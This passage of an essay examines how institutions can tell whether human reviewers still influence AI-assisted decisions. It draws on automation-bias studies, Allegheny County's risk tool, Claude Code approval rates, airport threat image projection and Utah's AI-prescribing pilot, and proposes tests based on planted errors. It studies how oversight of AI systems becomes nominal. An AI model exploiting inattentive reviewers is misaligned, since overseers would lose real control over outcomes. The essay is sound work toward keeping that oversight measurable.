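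These experiments were a hard test because the questions were so difficult that students in the first experiment initially got about half right, no better than guessing, and the model's answers were meant to persuade them. Most officials know more about their work than the students knew about the questions, and most software isn't designed to deceive its users. But an official who approves a recommendation and never learns how the case turned out is in much the same position as the students who got no feedback.

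Reviewers may also let an error pass because correcting it is a nuisance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a more favourable attitude to AI. An office that requires a written justification for every override, but not for approvals, probably discourages its staff from correcting errors in the same way.

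### Reviewers who do correct the machine

The best evidence that human review can work comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The county uses a tool that gives each report of possible child abuse or neglect a risk score from 1 to 20. Call workers see the score and decide whether to investigate. For some time after the tool was introduced in August 2016, a glitch fed it incorrect data, so some of the scores workers saw were wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared both versions with the workers' decisions.

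The tool marked the highest-risk cases as mandatory investigations, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close one without investigating. Workers nevertheless investigated only 66% of the marked cases, and 57% of those marked only because of the glitch. They compensated for errors even better when the displayed score was too low. Of the cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the others.

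The workers could do this without noticing the glitch because they had heard the call and could look up the family's records themselves. Their own reading of that information led them closer to the correct score than to the displayed one. When their judgement differed from the tool's score, the outcome often changed.

The 66% figure alone would have been ambiguous, because workers who disliked the tool and ignored it might also have refused a third of its recommendations. The difference between how workers responded to correct and incorrect scores shows that they used judgement. That difference is modest for the mandatory cases, though, and more than half of those with a false mark still led to an investigation. Some of these families may have needed one for reasons the score didn't cover.

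De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the review worked because the workers still had the original information and the time to look at it, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The Polish clerks also had the formal power to refuse a result, but little time to use it. The study can't show whether workers who joined later, and had always worked with a score, would do as well. If the skill came from years of deciding without the tool, it could fade as those workers leave, even if the number of staff stays the same.

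More recent experiments with experts also find less automation bias than the student experiments might suggest. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement about whether the share was above 25%. In another 29, the advice led them to correct a mistake. Time pressure did not make them give in to wrong advice more often, but it made their errors larger. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those in which the advice was right or matched the expert's view, so experts gave in more often than that when wrong advice contradicted a correct judgement.

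*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the public with West Point cadets on an identification task. The public switched to a wrong AI suggestion in 9.0% of cases and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice. Rejecting correct advice is also a failure of review, but it doesn't make the review nominal, because the reviewers are still influencing the outcome.

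A review of earlier experiments, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), found automation bias in nine studies and no such bias in four. In all four, experts did tasks that suited their expertise. Five of the nine hired online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Expertise and a stake in the task evidently help reduce the bias. However, Cigna's medical directors were doctors, and their expertise made no difference because the process gave them nothing to apply it to.

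### Low influence and falling influence

To show a divergence like that in tree rings, researchers need figures for both the count and the influence from at least two dates. The Polish and Cigna figures, and the comparison of pull requests within the same projects, each cover one period. They show that a count can be high while influence is low or unknown, but not that influence used to be higher. Cigna may have had no better period to compare with, because before PXDX existed it had often paid cheap claims without any review.

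Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, put users' approval rate for Claude Code at 93%. By August it was 97%, so refusals had fallen from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less attentive, but the agent may also have proposed fewer bad commands, or the users who refused most often may have switched to another mode. Nobody measured how many dangerous commands users caught at both dates, so we can't infer divergence from the rise.

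Sometimes the measured rate of human review itself falls. Amplifying, which tracks coding agents on GitHub, found a human reviewer on 55.7% of 230 accepted AI pull requests in larger projects between early May and early June 2026, and on 45.5% of 268 between mid-July and mid-August. A drop this large would be unusual by chance if the pull requests were independent, but several may come from the same project, and the mix of agents may have changed. If people really were reviewing less, the indicator tracked the decline correctly.

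People can also stop approving each action and still influence the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for newer users. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to correct the agent or give it missing technical information. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every step to stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run uninterrupted. The comparison may also be biased, because people who distrusted the agent probably stopped using it long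 before their 750th session.

Among Anthropic staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. People had less need to intervene, so the fall is weak evidence that they had lost control.

Two cases come closer to divergence. In the first, testers in the Claude Code experiment refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. A person still answered every request, so a log of human decisions would have looked equally complete throughout. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

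The other case is Allegheny County, which has records from before and after the tool's introduction. Call workers investigated about 45% of reports both before and after August 2016, probably because the agency had limited resources for investigations. A person still made every decision, but the choice of families changed. Among cases that the correct score would have marked as mandatory, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%, while workers investigated fewer of the low- and moderate-risk cases. The software had gained some influence over the outcomes, and neither the number of decisions nor the share of reports investigated would have revealed it.

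That shift may well have been an improvement. The share of investigations that ended without the family receiving services or joining an open case fell from 63% before the tool to 56% after. The shift was also partial, since the workers still rejected many of the tool's recommendations. De-Arteaga and colleagues could detect it because they had 19 months of decisions from before the tool arrived and could calculate the score each of those cases would have received.

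## How to test whether an indicator still works

An institution that expects to adopt AI can prepare for a before-and-after comparison like Allegheny County's by borrowing the steps researchers use to calibrate and verify tree rings.

### What takes the place of the thermometer

Researchers could detect the divergence because thermometers measure temperature without relying on trees. An institution likewise needs a measure of human influence that doesn't rely on counting people. Although no instrument records influence continuously, the institution can measure it in a small sample of decisions, for instance by having testers plant errors and checking whether reviewers correct them.

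| Step | With tree rings | With signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Record a baseline | Thermometer readings from before the divergence | Influence measured on a sample before AI arrives |
| Keep measuring directly | Thermometer readings from later summers | The same measurement on a sample from each later year |
| Fit the relation | Degrees of warmth for each unit of ring growth | Measured influence for a given number of signatures |
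| Test it on later periods | Compare estimates with readings left out of the fit | Compare expected influence with the later measurements |
| Repeat | Core new wood and keep the weather stations running | Measure again when the software, staff or rules change |

Testers have to run the baseline test on reviewers before the software arrives, because they can't run it retroactively. If staff already check one another's drafts, testers can put errors in those drafts, then put similar errors in the software's drafts later.

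If the count hardly changes, fitting is harder than it is with trees. When an office signs about 10,000 decisions every year, we can't fit a slope because we only have the level of influence that went with 10,000 signatures. Comparing large and small offices would give a slope, but it could be misleading, as the comparison between places was in Greenland.

The later tests should compare levels of influence rather than monthly ups and downs, which could still match well throughout a collapse.

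### Three ways to measure influence

The most direct test is to plant errors in some recommendations and record how many the reviewers catch. Testers withdraw any errors the reviewers miss before they can harm anyone. They also measure how often reviewers reject correct recommendations, because someone who rejected everything would catch every error. A reviewer's score is the percentage of wrong recommendations they reject minus the percentage of correct ones they reject. A reviewer who rejects 70% of wrong recommendations and 5% of correct ones scores 65 points, while one who rejects 30% of both scores zero.

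An office can also have staff decide a random share of cases without AI advice. Suppose they decide 500 cases from the files alone, while colleagues decide the same 500 with the software's recommendation, as usual. The office then looks at the cases where the unaided staff disagree with the software. If there are 60 of these and the advised colleagues side with the unaided staff in 45, the advised colleagues are mostly still using their own judgement. If they do so in only five, they are following the software in nearly all of the disputed cases.

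Some of that shift may be welcome, because the software may have corrected human mistakes. Two people also sometimes disagree without software, so the office should have a second unaided person decide some of the cases to measure how often that happens. The cases must be selected at random, because managers would probably pick easy ones. The comparison may also weaken over time, because staff who have worked with recommendations for five years may be worse at deciding without them. Their unaided decisions would then no longer show how well the office decided before it used the software.

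The third measurement tracks what happens to objections. A reviewer can spot an error and still change nothing, because a supervisor overrules the objection or the decision takes effect before anyone answers it. If reviewers catch 70% of planted errors and supervisors uphold half of the objections, the office corrects only 35% of the errors. A reader commenting on *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* similarly argues that planted cases concentrate on failures testers can foresee, and miss slow responses to correctly identified problems or a reluctance to act for fear of liability. Tracing objections would reveal the delays, but not the objections that staff stopped raising because earlier ones had changed nothing.

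### Fictional weapons in real luggage

Airports have long tested their security screeners with planted errors. In threat image projection, a computer adds an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The screener presses a button when something looks suspicious and learns at once whether the computer added it. Airports typically do this with 1–4% of bags and record the share of added images each screener detects. The EU requires extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise staff according to their scores.

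*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) compared screeners' scores on projected images of fictional threats with their results in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. The data covered four years at one European airport and included about 1.2 million responses to projected images and 1,184 covert tests. Screeners who detected more fictional items were also better at finding real ones. The odds of passing a covert test were nearly 50% higher for each standard deviation increase in a screener's score. An earlier study found a correlation of 0.31 in one data set and none in another, so the evidence that the method works is fairly recent and comes mainly from one airport.

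Screeners' scores on projected fictional items are better for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real weapons get through. Screeners found 79% of the items in covert tests and a higher share of the projected ones. Buser and colleagues warn against expecting someone who detects 90% of fictional items to detect 90% of real threats. Some of the projected images are too easy, and screeners at one international airport thought about a third looked unrealistic.

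Average scores at the airport rose over the four years, but we can't tell from the data whether the screeners became more skilled or learned to recognise the images. If an office reused its planted errors, its staff might also learn to recognise them, and the catch rate could hold steady while attention to real errors fell. The catch rate, which takes the place of the thermometer here, would then have drifted too. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year, and Buser and colleagues recommend replacing more of the easy ones as the average score approaches 90%.

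People are less likely to notice things they seldom see, and real bombs are extremely rare in luggage. At this airport, about one bag in 35 was meant to carry a fictional item. This keeps screeners more alert, which is one purpose of the system, but it also means that the score reflects the performance of people who see threats far more often than they would without the test. Screeners may also wrongly conclude that a bag is safe when the system indicates that a suspicious object was not one of its own images. Buser and colleagues therefore do not see projection as a replacement for covert tests.

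The same applies to an office whose software makes ten serious errors in 10,000 decisions. If testers add 100 more, reviewers will encounter ten planted errors for every real one, and reviewers in a similar office without planted errors may be much less alert.

It also takes many images to judge one person. Reliability is the share of the differences between scores that comes from real differences between people rather than from chance. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability

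r_k = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

In the first half-year of the study, 93 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, and a reliability of 0.9 would have required 357 images. By the last half-year, most screeners scored well and differed less from one another, so reaching 0.9 would have required 728 images, more than any of them saw in that period. Buser and colleagues advise a reliability of at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person. If an office spreads 100 planted errors among 20 reviewers, the combined results are useful for judging the office, but each reviewer is tested only five times, which is almost no use for judging them individually.

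### An invented example of an office

In this invented example, an office signs 10,000 decisions a year. Staff write the drafts in the first year, and software writes them in the second. Reviewers check every draft in both years. Each year, testers hide 100 errors among the drafts. They draw both sets of errors at random from the same pool, so neither set should be easier to find.

| | First year | Second year |
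|---|---|---|
| Decisions signed | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Planted errors | 100 | 100 |
| Planted errors caught | 70 | 14 |
| 95% range for the catch rate | 61–79% | 7–21% |

The 95% margin on a catch rate p measured with n planted errors is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

This gives margins of 9 percentage points for the first year and 7 for the second. The fall of 56 points has a margin of about 11, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The formula assumes that each planted error is a separate test. If two or three reviewers handled most of them, the true margins would be wider.

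There were 10,000 signatures in both years. The catch rate was 70% in the baseline year, so anyone relying on signatures would have estimated 70% again in the second year.

The fall in influence doesn't mean the decisions got worse. Suppose staff drafts contained 400 real errors and the software's drafts only 100, and that reviewers caught real errors as often as planted ones. Then 120 errors got through in the first year and 86 in the second. A manager might reasonably prefer the second year. But the office would now depend on the software staying accurate, and if the software's drafts came to contain 400 errors, about 344 would get through.

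### Utah's acne pilot

In October 2026 Utah began a one-year pilot that loosens human review in stages. An app from Nolla Health diagnoses acne from a questionnaire and a face scan, and can prescribe a short list of skin treatments. The table combines the rules in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* with the patient numbers in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

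| Stage | Patients | Review by physicians | Physician's name on the prescription |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two approve every prescription before it goes out | Yes |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | Yes |
| 3 | Later patients | One reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect | Yes |

The last column is an involvement indicator, and it stays the same throughout because every prescription goes out under a human physician's licence, whether two physicians have checked it or none has. Utah publishes this openly, and the name still identifies who is responsible for the prescription. But anyone who counted physicians' names would not detect any of the change in review.

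To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight.

Results from 100 patients support only modest conclusions about later patients. If physicians agree with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate of agreement runs from about 89% to 98%. Seeing no serious adverse events in 100 patients is compatible with a rate as high as 3%, and seeing none in 500 with a rate as high as 0.6%. That may be good enough for acne creams. Nolla's chief medical adviser said the company had also tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. Those tests could provide good evidence about the AI's accuracy, but not about how carefully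 physicians will review it once the service is running.

Like a low override rate, the agreement rate could reflect either good prescriptions or inattentive physicians. Requiring two independent approvals reduces the risk of inattention, though both physicians may trust the same plausible recommendation. Utah would learn more from the first stage if physicians wrote their own treatment plans for some patients before seeing the AI's, and if some recommendations contained planted errors. It would then have a baseline for both its reviewers and the software.

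Applying even excellent first-stage results to later patients assumes that the patients, the app and the physicians stay much the same. Utah dealt with a similar assumption in an earlier pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. The AI could originally move to lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total, but the state now requires 250 for each group of medicines. This change is sensible because a good record with one group of medicines is weak evidence about another. The same caution applies to a new version of the software.

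The monthly samples could catch a later decline, but only if they include enough cases and the reviewers are attentive. Suppose the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and 20 contain a serious mistake. A 10% sample will include two of them on average, and none in about one month in eight. A physician who caught only 14% of the mistakes in the sample, like the reviewers in the invented office, would find none in about three months out of four.

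A critical failure or severe adverse event would return the pilot to full human review, which works only if enough physicians are available and still in practice. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess in advance whether they could restore human decision-making, and a fallback like Utah's would be worth rehearsing. The contract, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), allows the company to share records with outside auditors whom the state has vetted. These auditors would also be well suited to planting errors, since neither the company nor its physicians would know where the errors were.

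### What the law asks of a reviewer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, including those that help decide who receives public benefits. Designers must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, reject its output and stop it. Most of these requirements concern what a person is able to do.

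Article 14 does not yet apply to these systems. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists human oversight among the duties that the Commission proposed to delay. The final amendments came into force in July 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the starting date for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

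European data-protection law applies a closer test to the individual decision. Regulators' guidelines from 2018 require a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the outcome and who considers all the relevant data. A "token gesture" is not enough. The British test described earlier is similar. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further, ruling that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The court's test comes closest to establishing who influenced the outcome, and an office could help establish this by having staff decide a random share of cases without the score.

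None of these tests sets a minimum catch rate. The reviewers who caught 14 errors in 100 might be competent, have full authority and open every file, and so meet most of the formal conditions, but their result would still make it hard to argue that the review was meaningful. A high catch rate would be weaker evidence for a meaningful review than a low one is against it, because an organisation that tests itself has an incentive to plant easy errors.

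### What testing costs and what it misses

If a careful review takes three hours per claim, 100 planted claims use 300 hours of reviewers' time, plus the time needed to invent them. Detecting smaller changes in the catch rate takes more planted claims. With 100 a year, a fall from 70% to 60% would be within the margin of error for the difference, which is about 13 points. With 400 a year, the margin drops below 7 points.

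Managers should use the results to assess the office as a whole, because individual scores would usually be too noisy to justify punishing anyone. Staff would also have less reason to warn each other about planted cases or reject anything unfamiliar than if managers punished individuals. An outside body should hold the planted errors and publish the results for every year, including the bad ones.

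Testers can plant an error only if they know the correct answer. As software becomes better than staff at some tasks, its most important mistakes may be ones that nobody in the office could invent or recognise. Planted errors also don't test whether software removes good options before a person sees them, but an office could test for this separately. If a program shortlists ten of 500 job applicants, testers could add a few randomly chosen rejected applicants to the shortlist and see how often the manager picks one. If the manager often does, the program has been excluding people the manager wanted.

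Many institutions have already adopted AI without recording a baseline. They can start measuring now and detect any further decline, but they can't find out how much influence their staff had before. Comparing themselves with others won't help much either, since each institution would be using its own measure. Moon and Boudreaux note that no widely accepted measures exist for the erosion of human decision-making.

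A low catch rate also covers only the people who review decisions. The researcher who directed the AI proof of Fermat's Last Theorem checked almost none of its steps but had chosen the goal. To detect the influence of such a choice, testers would have to change an initial instruction and see whether the outcome changes.
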